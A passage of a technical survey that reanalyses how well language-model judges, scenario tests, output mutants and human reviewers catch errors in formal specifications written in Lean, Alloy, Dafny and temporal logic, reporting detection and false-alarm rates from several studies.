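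Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to improve the method, but for errors of this kind a stronger prover would make it worse. The method is more reliable when the wrong version is false, because a false statement implies everything, including probes that should not follow. The reported 94% for quantifier errors would be easier to explain if most of those statements were false, but the published counts don't separate false statements from true ones.

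Mohammad and Sheikh also mistake a real error for a harmless one in one of their case studies. The theorem is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if only the identity maps to the identity, no two elements map to the same place. The formalization uses "monoid" instead of "group", which drops the condition that every element has an inverse. They call this a difference of convention and report that every probe gave the expected result.

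But the monoid version is false. One counterexample maps the natural numbers under addition to the set {0, 1}, where combining two elements gives the larger. It sends 0 to 0 and every positive number to 1. Only 0 maps to the identity, yet 1 and 2 both map to 1. The probes therefore missed a real error.

Mohammad and Sheikh also tested the method on 384 statements that a language model had written and two experts had labelled. For these natural errors, they report only agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa was 0.77 for the targeted probes and 0.58 for the judge, compared with 0.81 between the two experts.

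The same kappa can correspond to different detection rates. If 19.4% of the statements are wrong, which is the error rate reported for the model that wrote them, a kappa of 0.77 fits both a checker that detects 77% of errors with 3% false alarms and one that detects 89% with 7%. At 3% false alarms, the judge's kappa of 0.58 would mean that it detects just over half of the errors. If the false-alarm rates stayed at 3%, both methods found a smaller share of the natural errors than of the planted ones, though the probes still found more than the judge.

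### A judge with perfect recall

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to reach a similar conclusion about back-translation. It tested three checkers on Lean versions of problems from China's college entrance exam, including some wrong versions written by language models. All three checkers used DeepSeek-V3 (2024) as their language model. One was a plain judge, and another translated the statement back into English and measured its similarity to the problem. The third, LeanScorer, lists the problem's conditions and conclusions, has the model rate the formal version of each, and rejects the statement if there is a single major inconsistency.

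The judge had 73% precision and 100% recall, while back-translation had 93% and 50%. To work out how many errors each method missed, we need to know which class is positive, and Yu and colleagues contradict themselves on that. They write that back-translation's low recall means it missed many inconsistencies, which would make wrong statements positive. Later they use "false positives" for wrong statements that LeanScorer accepted, which would make correct ones positive.

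| Checker | Precision | Recall | If correct is positive: for every 100 correct statements | If wrong is positive: for every 100 wrong statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 73% | 100% | passes all 100, and 37 wrong ones | flags all 100, and 37 correct ones |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | passes 50, and 4 wrong ones | flags 50, and 4 correct ones |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | passes 89, and 6 wrong ones | flags 89, and 6 correct ones |

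The first reading is more likely. LeanScorer outputs a correctness score, and its design makes it stricter than a plain judge, so it should accept fewer wrong statements and reject a few more correct ones. The first reading fits this pattern. Under the second, the plain judge would be stricter than LeanScorer and would catch every error.

If correct statements count as positives, back-translation missed few errors but rejected half of the correct statements, while the judge missed many errors and may have missed all of them. A checker that always answers "valid" would also get 73% precision and 100% recall if 27% of the statements were wrong, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many were.

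Back-translation was also much stricter than the judge. Randomly rejecting half of the statements that the judge passed would give the judge the same false-alarm rate as back-translation. For every 100 correct statements, about 50 would then still pass, along with 18 or 19 wrong ones, while back-translation let through only 4 wrong ones.

On this reading, back-translation did better than the judge, the opposite of the DriftBench result. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because DriftBench compared the methods at 3% false alarms and this comparison is at 50%. Which method is better can depend on how many false alarms are acceptable.

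Because LeanScorer checks each part of a statement separately, it occasionally passed model-written statements that included everything from the problem as an assumption and left only "True" to prove. Every condition and conclusion was present, but proving the theorem would show nothing about the problem.

### Nearly identical wrong statements

A wrong statement is harder for a judge to catch if it looks almost the same as the right one. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, started from 800 mathematical problems with valid Lean statements and used Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) to make small changes to each one. They kept the versions that still compiled and had people check that the meaning had changed. The judges were QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, two open models from 2025.

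It is unclear how similar the wrong versions were to the correct statements. The main text describes keeping only changes that left the statement more than 95% similar, character by character. The appendix describes rejecting those changes to make the test harder, but that would remove the changes that are hardest to see. The precision figures also imply two wrong statements for each correct one, although the paper describes four. This discrepancy doesn't affect the detection and false-alarm rates.

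Here "positive" clearly means consistent with the problem, so a false positive is a missed error. QwQ-32B missed 8.3% of the errors and rejected 32.4% of the correct statements, while Qwen3-32B missed 9.5% and rejected 26.3%. When Guo and colleagues passed a statement only if both judges accepted it, missed errors fell to 5.8%, but rejections of correct statements rose to 40.3%.

If the two judges had missed errors independently, both would have missed the same error less than 1% of the time (8.3% × 9.5%). In fact, both missed 5.8% of the errors, so each judge missed most of the errors that the other missed. Combining them is also not much better than just making one judge stricter. Adding random flags to QwQ-32B until its false-alarm rate matched the pair's 40.3% would reduce its missed errors to 7.3%. Judges from different developers might miss fewer of the same errors, but this experiment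 used two models from the same family.

Guo and colleagues built the combined judge into a system that formalizes problems and revises each statement until the compiler and both judges accept it or the system runs out of attempts. On CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, the judges accepted 65% of the system's statements on average. Three experts reviewed one statement for each problem and, by majority vote, found 49% correct.

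If the experts' sample was typical, at least a quarter of the accepted statements must therefore have been wrong. The detection and false-alarm rates from the planted errors imply a share of less than a tenth. Combinatorics may be harder to judge, but the revision process could also explain the gap. Each new attempt gives a wrong statement another chance to get past the judges, and the system learned from attempts that had got past them.

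### When the same judges become strict or lenient

Newer and larger models aren't necessarily steadier judges. In *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all from 2026, judged Lean theorems that AI systems had written for postgraduate and research-level problems. Each model judged each theorem three times, and the majority of the nine answers became the panel's verdict. Two mathematicians assessed the same theorems independently and discussed any disagreements. All the errors occurred naturally rather than being seeded.

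The following counts are reconstructed from the published scores. Of 242 theorems that compiled, 43 were correct. The panel flagged 186 of the 199 wrong theorems, but also 39 of the 43 correct ones. Only 4 of the 17 theorems it passed were correct. A checker that rejected every theorem would have agreed with the mathematicians on 82% of them, compared with 79% for the panel.

Han and colleagues used the same panel on versions of ProofNet's undergraduate theorems that Llama 3.1 8B (2024) wrote. They excluded the 31% of problems whose reference statements had known faults. The panel was much more lenient here, passing 74 of 90 statements, including 10 of the 18 wrong ones.

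| Judge | Statements | Errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Guo and colleagues' altered statements | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | The same | 90.5% | 26.3% |
| Both, flagging if either does | The same | 94.2% | 40.3% |
| Panel of three models | Han and colleagues' advanced theorems | 93.5% | 90.7% |
| The same panel | ProofNet theorems | 44.4% | 11.1% |

The last detection rate is uncertain because it is based on only 18 wrong statements (the 95% interval is 25% to 66%), but the change in false alarms is too large to be chance. The advanced theorems are longer, and their reference solutions contain an average of 4.5 supporting definitions or lemmas, compared with none in ProofNet. A long formalization has more places where a judge can find an apparent error, real or not. GPT-5.3-Codex, the judge in the Verus experiment, had a 74% detection rate and an 8% false alarm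 rate.

Han and colleagues' own method uses "shadows", a set of simpler statements that together are equivalent to the intended theorem. If the theorem has two conclusions, for example, each conclusion can be a shadow. A generated theorem passes only if Lean can derive every shadow from it and can derive it from all the shadows together. The first check catches a missing conclusion, and the second catches an extra one.

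True theorems imply each other here as well. But each check uses a proof that Han and colleagues prepared in advance, usually a very short one, so the check will normally fail if the generated theorem has the wrong content. The method passed 40 of the 43 correct theorems and none of the 199 wrong ones. It rejected the other three correct theorems because they used different names for supporting definitions or left them out.

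The shadows come from a reference formalization that experts have already checked, so they can provide labels for testing a judge but can't replace the judge when someone formalizes a new requirement. A team then has to rely on a judge whose strictness may change with the material. The team should first run the judge on a sample of its own specifications that experts have found correct, because a false-alarm rate measured on another collection could be far too low or far too high.

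## Testing scenarios, test cases and mutants

A model judge can be strict with one set of formulas and lenient with another. Scenario testing removes part of this uncertainty because a solver checks whether a formula allows a given situation. Someone still has to choose the situations and decide whether each one should be allowed.

### Two tests and a formula that passes both

Positive scenarios, which the requirement allows, expose formulas that are too strict. Negative scenarios, which it forbids, expose formulas that are too weak.

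For "Only students can be enrolled in courses", Cunha and Macedo show one test of each kind, both written by GPT-5:

- Positive: the only person is a student, who takes one course.
- Negative: a professor who isn't a student takes two courses, and a student takes one of them.

The formula with the reversed implication, which requires every student to take a course, passes the positive test because the only student takes one. It fails the negative test because it doesn't restrict professors. A different positive test, with a student who takes no course this term, would also catch the error, since the requirement allows that situation but the formula forbids it.

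The students' most common wrong answer, `all p : Professor | no p.enrolled`, passes both of GPT-5's tests. The positive scenario contains no professor, so the formula has nothing to forbid. In the negative scenario a professor takes courses, so the formula forbids it, as it should. Everyone in the two tests is either a professor or a student, and for such people this formula gives the same results as the correct one. To catch it, a test needs somebody who is both or neither:

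```
run ProfessorWhoStudies {
  some P1 : Person, C1 : Course {
    Person = P1
    Professor = P1
    Student = P1
    Course = C1
    enrolled = P1 -> C1
  }
} for 3 expect 1
```

This command runs the solver to find a situation that fits the description and satisfies the formula. In the description, the only person is both a professor and a student and takes the only course. A complete test would also specify the teaching, projects and grades. `expect 1` means that the solver should find such a situation. With the professor formula it finds none, so the formula is too strict.

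Changing the two middle lines to `Professor = none` and `Student = none`, and the last line to `expect 0`, gives a negative test in which somebody who is neither a professor nor a student takes a course. The professor formula allows this, so it is also too weak. Either test is enough to catch the faulty formula.

### What GPT-5's tests caught

Cunha and Macedo tested whether GPT-5 can find such scenarios when its prompt doesn't include the wrong formulas. They used 43 requirements from four Alloy4Fun exercises: the university model, a photo-sharing network, a production line and a train station. For each requirement, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 received the model and all earlier requirements, and wrote equal numbers of positive and negative tests. They then ran the tests on the students' wrong formulas, using one formula for each distinct wrong meaning. A formula escaped detection if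 it passed every test.

| Tests of each kind | Requirements counted | Wrong formulas | Undetected | Pooled share undetected | Mean share undetected per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 5,587 | 2,204 | 39.4% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 34 | 4,623 | 814 | 17.6% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 36 | 4,395 | 525 | 11.9% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 35 | 5,129 | 446 | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 35 | 4,816 | 348 | 7.2% | 6.4% |

The mean detection rate rose from about 62% with one test of each kind to about 94% with five. The errors were mistakes people had actually made, which makes the result more useful than the same rate on seeded errors.

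Cunha and Macedo define the "Undetected" column, which they call "Missed", in two opposite ways. In their list of metrics, it is the number of wrong formulas that the tests can detect, but in their discussion, it is the number they miss. The second meaning must be right, because under the first, larger sets of tests would catch fewer errors.

Each row also covers a different set of requirements. The row with four tests of each kind has one fewer requirement than the row above it, but 734 more wrong formulas. Small differences between rows, such as 7.5% versus 6.4%, may therefore come from the different requirements.

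The overall improvement can't be explained by the rows covering different requirements. The first row covers 41 of the 43 requirements and the last covers 35, so at least 33 appear in both. With one test of each kind, the mean share of errors that escaped for those 33 would be 23% even if every error had escaped for the other eight requirements in the first row. With five of each, it is at most 7%.

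A few tests could have caught most of the errors that escaped. Cunha and Macedo found by exhaustive search that, for most requirements, two positive and two negative tests can catch every wrong formula, using at most three people, three courses and so on. GPT-5's ten tests caught every wrong formula for only 5 of 35 requirements. The search had access to the wrong formulas, which no test writer has in advance, but its results show that GPT-5's main limitation was its choice of scenarios.

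### Estimating the false-alarm rate

The table counts a requirement only if all its tests were valid, meaning that they compiled, respected the earlier requirements and agreed with the exercise's hidden correct formula. Users don't have this formula, so they can't filter tests this way. The filter removed 8 of the 43 requirements when GPT-5 wrote five tests of each kind. It also guarantees that the correct formula passes every remaining test, so the experiment can't measure false alarms.

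In another part of the study, Cunha and Macedo had GPT-5 write three tests of each kind for all 43 requirements, three times over. They examined the 30 invalid tests among the 774 requested. Eleven didn't compile, which a user would notice, five broke an earlier requirement, and 14 had the wrong expected result.

Those 14 tests belong to 8 of the 129 sets. Three of these sets are the ones for "colleagues" described earlier. Three more are for a rule that users "can" see certain ads, which GPT-5 took to mean that they must see them. Two other requirements each had one set with a wrong test. In all 8 sets the correct formula would fail at least one test, so the false-alarm rate would be at least 6%. It could reach 10% if the five tests that broke earlier requirements each caused a false alarm in a different set.

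Tests can also hide an error in a formula if both are based on the same misreading of the requirement. This could easily happen when one model writes both, and the passing tests would make the wrong formula look well checked.

The share of valid tests also depends on the prompt and the model. For GPT-5, it was 96% when the prompt contained five example tests, 79% with one and 46% with none, mostly because of syntax errors. With the five-example prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 81% and GPT-5 Mini 67%. Cunha and Macedo measured detection only for GPT-5.

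### Changing the output

For a program, a scenario consists of an input and an output. A simple way to make negative scenarios is to take a correct pair and change the output. The result is an output mutant, which a good specification should reject.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turned this into a score. If a specification accepts every expected output, its completeness is the share of changed outputs it rejects, with up to five changes per test. Each change flips true to false, adds to or subtracts from a number, or drops or inserts an array element.

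Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. With a few exceptions, those that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. One exception was the specification for finding shared elements, which experts had labelled "strong" but which scored 0.6. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the expected output is [4,5]. The specification rejects [6] but accepts the incomplete lists [4] and [5].

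A changed output isn't always wrong. The list [5,4] also contains exactly the shared elements, and the request doesn't mention order. If an experimenter reordered the output and counted the result as wrong, a correct specification would score lower for accepting it. Expected outputs can be wrong too. One test in the collection gave the cube of 5 as 25, so a correct specification failed it.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar score to train language models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the model then proposes plausible wrong outputs. The reward for a specification increases with the number of these outputs it rejects.

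One of their examples is a program that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification in the table covers only nonempty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the array.

| Input | Program's output | Changed output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
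| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak specification accepts 100 because 100 is at least as large as every element. It scores 1/4, and the stronger one scores 3/4. If the stronger one also required −1 for an empty array, it would score 4/4.

The last row shows why a high score doesn't establish that a specification matches the user's intent. If the user doesn't care what happens with an empty array, accepting 99 is fine, but it still lowers the score. If the program had a bug, the expected output would reflect the bug too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how tightly a specification describes the program. To validate intent, the expected outputs have to come from the user or from tests the user trusts.

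A specification can also reject every wrong output by rejecting everything. For this reason, Huang and colleagues reward rejections only after a verifier has proved that the program meets the specification. When they removed the reward for passing verification from the training of a small model, its rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the share of its specifications that passed verification fell from 4.4% to below the 1.7% measured before this training. Studies that report a rejection rate should therefore also report the share of correct outputs that the specification accepts, just as a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate.

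### Buggy programs and pairs of languages

Experimenters can also get wrong outputs by running buggy programs. Dai and colleagues did this to evaluate a technique that compares formalizations in two languages. Their system has a language model formalize a task ten times, then cuts the results into pieces in two different ways. Each set of pieces becomes the vocabulary of a small language, and the system chooses the cuts so that the original formulas have a different structure in each language. The model then formalizes the task again in both languages. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves that a formula in one language is equivalent to a formula in the other.

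The aim is to avoid accepting a mistake just because a model makes it often. In one task, a program must return the last position in an array where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, a model wrote a correct formula 5 times, but 8 times it wrote one that allows −1 for every array. Plurality voting, which accepts the most common meaning, would choose the wrong formula. That formula would miss the bug in a program that never checks the second number and so returns −1 for [6,0,1,2,3], although 0 is smaller than 6.

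Dai and colleagues tested the technique on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. Among accepted specifications that allowed the correct outputs, those from the two-language method rejected 98.6% of the buggy programs on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench, while those from voting rejected 92.8% and 78.3%.

These percentages leave out accepted specifications that failed on correct outputs. Of all specifications the two-language method accepted, only 44% to 69%, depending on the model and problem set, passed every test with a correct output and rejected every buggy program. Some of the others may be correct, because a solver timeout could also count against a specification.

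The method accepted a specification for only 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. The method's specifications may be better partly because they belong to easier tasks. Voting could also be made more selective, for instance by requiring a larger majority, so a fairer comparison would have both methods accept the same share of tasks.

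Dai and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the two languages reduce repeated mistakes. They compared pairs of wrong formulas and counted how often both had the same meaning. The share fell from 25.2% within one ordinary language to 21.9% across the two special ones on HumanEval+, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval+ the effect is small, and most of the shared mistakes remain.

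Disagreement between the languages can also be useful. One task is to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, and the task description doesn't mention empty words. For an empty word, 8 of 10 formulas in one language gave "no", while all 10 in the other gave "yes". Asking the user about this case would settle which reading they want.

### Scenarios that separate candidates

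A program can search for such cases systematically. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, start with several formulas and generate a set of scenarios that tells them all apart. The simpler of their two algorithms works like this:

1. Put all the candidate formulas in one group.
2. Ask a solver for a situation that at least one formula in the group allows and at least one forbids.
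3. Split the group into the formulas that allow it and those that forbid it.
4. Repeat for every group that still has more than one formula, reusing earlier situations where possible.

Two scenarios are enough for the three enrolment formulas:

| Scenario | Correct formula | Reversed implication | Professor formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor who is also a student takes a course | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
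| A student takes no course | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

A user who would allow both situations is left with the correct formula, while one who would forbid both is left with none because no candidate matches what they want.

With k scenarios there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of answers, so separating N formulas takes at least log₂ N scenarios. It never takes more than N − 1, because each split adds one group and there are at most N groups. Cunha and Macedo tested two algorithms on 28 requirements from Alloy4Fun, combining the correct formula for each requirement with the most common wrong ones. The simpler algorithm needed a median of 14 scenarios to separate 28 candidate formulas. The other finds the smallest possible set, which tended to be about half the size, but it often ran out of time when there were many candidates.

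The smallest set of scenarios isn't always the best. In Cunha and Macedo's main example, four formulas are possible repairs to a rule about who may have keys to a secure laboratory, and two scenarios are enough to separate them. Two yes-or-no answers have four possible patterns, and each pattern matches one repair, so the user's answers always select a repair, even if all four are wrong. With 14 scenarios and 28 candidates, only 28 of the 16,384 possible patterns match a candidate, so the user is much more likely to discover when none of them is right.

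The experiment doesn't provide a detection rate. The correct formula was always among the candidates, and Cunha and Macedo measured only the running time and the number of scenarios. To measure detection, an experimenter could leave the correct formula out of some candidate sets and count how often people who classify the scenarios still select a formula.

### Mutation as a source of errors and as a check

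An experimenter can seed errors by mutating a correct formula. A validation technique can also mutate the formula under test, have a solver find a scenario on which the formula and its mutant differ, and ask the user whether to allow that scenario. If both use the same mutation rules, the technique looks better than it is.

Suppose the experimenter and the validation technique both use the rule that swaps the two sides of `implies`. The experimenter applies it to the correct enrolment formula and gets the reversed one. The technique applies it to the reversed formula and gets the correct one back. The solver then finds a situation on which the two formulas differ, such as a student who takes no course. Since one of the formulas is correct, a correct answer from the user exposes the other as wrong. The same happens for every error seeded with this rule, so the detection rate is 100% if the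 user always answers correctly.

The students' professor formula has no implication to swap. Suppose the technique can also change types and replaces `Professor` with `Person`. The mutant, `all p : Person | no p.enrolled`, forbids everybody from taking courses. Whether the user discovers the error then depends on which situation the solver happens to find. If it finds a student who takes a course, the professor formula and the user would both allow this, so the error would go unnoticed. If it finds somebody who takes a course but is neither a professor nor a student, the user would discover the error.

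The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of errors that the technique's rules can reverse, and g the share of the other errors that it catches by luck. If the user answers correctly,

detection rate = r + (1 − r) × g

When all the seeds come from the technique's own reversible rules, r and the detection rate are both 100%. If those rules reverse only 20% of natural errors and g is 40%, the detection rate on natural errors is 52%.

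Tests have the same problem if someone chooses them for catching certain mutants and then scores them on those mutants. The overlap can also be less direct. In the DriftBench experiment, the targeted probes tested for the same classes of error that the experimenters had planted.

*SpecRL* has a similar overlap because it uses one procedure to create the wrong outputs for both training and evaluation, although for different programs. A model could learn to reject the kinds of output that this procedure tends to produce. Huang and colleagues also report the share of specifications that are provably at least as strong as the dataset's own, which doesn't depend on wrong outputs. For their largest model, training raised this share from 2.9% to 5.9%, which suggests that the specifications did improve.

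In Cunha and Macedo's experiment with GPT-5, the errors came from students and the tests came from a language model, so shared mutation rules couldn't inflate the detection rate. Cunha and Macedo acknowledge that GPT-5's training data may have included the students' formulas, which were public, but they consider this a minor risk because the dataset contains no test cases. Experimenters testing a mutation-based technique should also use natural errors where possible. Otherwise, they should seed errors with mutation rules that the technique doesn't have, and report results for any overlapping rules separately.

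### When a person classifies the scenarios

In most of these experiments, a correct formula or a reference program determines the right answer for each scenario. In practice, a person has to decide and can make mistakes.

If somebody classifies each scenario correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will classify all ten of a requirement's scenarios correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). So a correct formula would conflict with at least one answer about 40% of the time. More scenarios catch more wrong formulas but also cause more false alarms. Asking the person to reconsider each conflict would remove some false alarms, and so would a tool such as PICK, which discards a formula only after repeated conflicts.

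Neither remedy helps much when the mistake is a misunderstanding. The professor formula is wrong about a professor who is also a student. Someone who thinks professors can't be students may forbid that scenario, as the formula does, and so miss the error. If a set of scenarios catches a share d of errors when every answer is correct, and the person classifying the scenarios shares the misunderstanding behind a fraction k of those errors, the detection rate falls to d × (1 − k). With d = 94% and k = one third, it is about 63%. The value of k is probably smaller if someone else wrote the formula. A concrete case may also help people notice a false assumption, since a picture of a professor who is also a student can make them ask whether that is possible, while the formula doesn't.

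People also know things that the formula under test isn't meant to express. In GPT-5's positive test for the enrolment requirement, the course has no teacher. The enrolment rule permits this, but a later requirement says that courses must have teachers. Somebody who knows how universities work might reject the scenario for that reason, which would make the correct enrolment formula look wrong. The person therefore needs to know which requirement the scenario tests, and the scenario should satisfy all the others where possible.

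Judging the scenarios also takes a lot of work. Five tests of each kind for 43 requirements make 430 scenarios, and many contain irrelevant details. GPT-5's negative enrolment test, for example, includes a second person and a grade. Some scenarios will also raise questions the person has never considered, so the experimenter should let the person answer "unclear" and report how often this happens.

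An experimenter can measure how much these problems affect the detection and false-alarm rates by having people classify a sample of scenarios without seeing any formulas. The experimenter then calculates both rates twice, first with the reference answers and then with the people's answers.

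## Testing human reviewers

People can also check a specification by reading it, without any scenarios. Few researchers have measured how well this works for formal specifications. There is more evidence on requirements documents, because software engineers have been counting the faults that reviewers find in them for more than thirty years. They ran into many of the problems that researchers have to solve in an experiment on formulas.

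### Faults that every team misses

Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, planted a known number of faults in one document and asked nine teams to find as many as they could. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi report in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* that the document described a railway traffic control system and that each team of three final-year students had six hours. The average team found 35.1% of the faults, and the nine teams together found 77.8%.

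If all the faults had been equally easy to find and the nine teams had worked independently, together they would have found 98% (1 − 0.649⁹). They found fewer because some faults were hard for every team to find. Kantorowitz and colleagues saw the same thing when they planted 18 faults in a two-page description of a system for a costume shop. All seven teams missed three of the faults, and at least one team missed each of the other 15.

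They fitted a simple model to these results, in which some faults would never be found, however many teams looked. For the other faults, the chance that one team finds a fault falls in a straight line from 90% for the easiest to zero for the hardest. For final-year students, about 20% of faults would never be found, so the predicted detection rate for a single team is 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 2 = 36%, close to the measured rates. If the model is right, adding reviewers with the same training can't raise the detection rate above 80%.

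Adding reviewers also adds false alarms, which these experiments didn't measure. Kantorowitz and colleagues ignored everything the students reported except the faults they had planted. If nine teams each independently flagged 10% of the correct requirements, together they would flag about 61% of them.

### Reading with a procedure

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested whether people find more faults when told how to look for them. Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, each reviewed two specifications, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

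Both experiments used natural faults. The researchers found 42 in the first specification and 26 in the second, so the detection rates are shares of the faults they knew about. Each specification was mostly in a formal tabular notation, with an overview in plain English.

Each reviewer read alone for up to two hours, using one of three methods. Ad hoc readers received a list of fault types and no other help. Checklist readers also received questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the third method, each member of a team received a different "scenario", which here means a series of steps for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions, and not a concrete situation that a specification should allow or forbid.

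These are the average shares of faults that teams found, calculated from the published rate for each inspection:

| Method | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 37% (13 inspections) | 26% (4 inspections) |
| Checklist | 33% (8) | 16% (4) |
| Reading procedures | 51% (11) | 38% (4) |

The checklist, which was the industry standard, was no better than the ad hoc method. The reading procedures were better than both, although they covered only about half the faults that the checklist did. Porter and colleagues found that students who used these procedures were no worse at finding the other faults. The professionals did worse than the students with every method, possibly because the students were taking a course in formal methods and were more used to the notation. The exact figures for professionals are uncertain because there were only four inspections per method.

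After reading alone, the members of each team met to combine their lists. During the meetings, the student teams found another 3.9% of all faults and the professional teams another 5.0%. But the teams also left out faults that a member had already found, 7.2% of the total for the students and 6.7% for the professionals. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have convinced the finder that the fault wasn't real, or that the finder may have been unable to reconstruct the problem. An experimenter can therefore skip the meeting, collect individual answers and combine them afterwards.

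In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tested a reading technique with software developers at NASA, using documents with planted defects. Each reader reviews the document as someone who will use it. A reader acting as a tester, for example, writes a test for every requirement and notes where the document doesn't give enough information to do so. In the main run, 14 developers found 24.6% of the defects in two general documents with their usual technique and 32.1% with the new one.

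Every participant used the usual technique first and the new one two days later. This order made sense because people can't unlearn a procedure and return to reading as before. But practice could account for some of the improvement, as the researchers acknowledge. A separate group that used the usual technique on both days would have let them measure this effect, but they had too few volunteers.

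### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues tested people on formal specifications, using a game to avoid disputes about intent. In the game, blue robots on a grid must fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red robot. A specification, written in signal temporal logic (STL), restricts where the blue robots may go. STL is similar to LTL, but its operators have time limits, so `F[0,20](x)` means that x holds at some time from 0 to 20. A specification is valid if every route that satisfies it wins the game.

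A simplified example would be:

```
F[0,20](at_flag) and F[20,30](at_home)
```

A robot that obeys this formula reaches the flag by time 20 and is home at some point in the next ten steps. Most routes that come to mind would win, but the formula is invalid because it omits the red robots and so also allows a route that runs into one.

Sixty-two adults took part. Many were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods. After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications drawn at random from 60. They marked each one as valid, invalid because no route can satisfy it, or invalid because some route that satisfies it loses. The specifications were shown as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

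The participants chose the right answer 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but because half of the specifications were valid, answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%.

The 45% isn't a detection rate, because participants who recognized that a specification was invalid but gave the wrong reason received no credit. Their answers would still have helped a team trying to catch errors, so a detection rate would count every "invalid" answer as a flag, whether or not the reason was right.

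The format made no significant difference to accuracy. This is disappointing for back-translation, because the text format was a faithful, symbol-by-symbol translation into English and so couldn't contain a language model's mistakes. Participants still preferred the text, and several wrote that it helped to see what the symbols meant. If each format accounted for a third of the 1,860 judgements, the margin of error on a difference between two formats was at least six percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected a large benefit but could have missed a small one.

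More complex specifications weren't significantly harder either, though the range was narrow. The longest had 49 symbols, and none had more than four levels of nesting. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more mistakes on more complex specifications and suspect that stronger factors masked the effect.

Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Familiarity was weakly associated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). The familiar participants were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so in this small group it was no guide to which answers to trust. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

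These results contradict the common assumption that people can interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social-science research in support, but none of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

### Affirmation bias

The participants did much better on valid specifications than on invalid ones, a pattern Siu and colleagues call an affirmation bias. They gave more right answers than wrong ones on the valid specifications (Cohen's d = 0.82), but more wrong answers than right ones on those that were invalid because a route could lose (d = −1.12). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 is large.

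The three answer options partly explain the second effect size. Someone choosing at random would get two thirds of both the valid and the invalid items wrong, so having more wrong answers than right ones doesn't prove a bias. The evidence for the bias is that people did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. They got more than half of the valid ones right but only 45% overall, so they must have got less than about 40% of the invalid ones right.

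Because of this gap, a reviewer's overall accuracy, like a model judge's, depends on the share of specifications that are invalid. For example, a reviewer who correctly judges 60% of valid specifications and 30% of invalid ones, rates consistent with the published results, would score 45% if half the specifications were invalid and 57% if one in ten were.

Two explanations could account for the pattern. People may prefer to answer "valid", especially when they are unsure, or they may look for a winning route and stop once they find one. Siu and colleagues also suggest the second explanation. Stopping at the first winning route would produce the same answers even in someone with no preference for "valid", because a valid specification and a faulty one can both allow that route.

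The explanations call for different remedies. If people prefer to say yes, it could help to change the question by showing them the correct formula and a wrong one side by side and asking which is right, so they can't agree with everything. Siu and colleagues recommend trying this kind of choice. If people stop looking too soon, they need help finding a losing route, which changing the question won't provide.

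The side-by-side test is also an imperfect measure of ordinary review. The two formulas differ only where the error is, so reviewers can see where to look by comparing them, which they can't do when they review a single formula.

Siu and colleagues also looked for the bias in data from Greenman and colleagues' study of LTL, in which people with some training decided whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones for both matches and mismatches in every group, except for mismatches in one round with students. That exception fits the idea that people find it harder to say no, but it is much weaker evidence than the capture-the-flag results.

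### Making reviewers show their work

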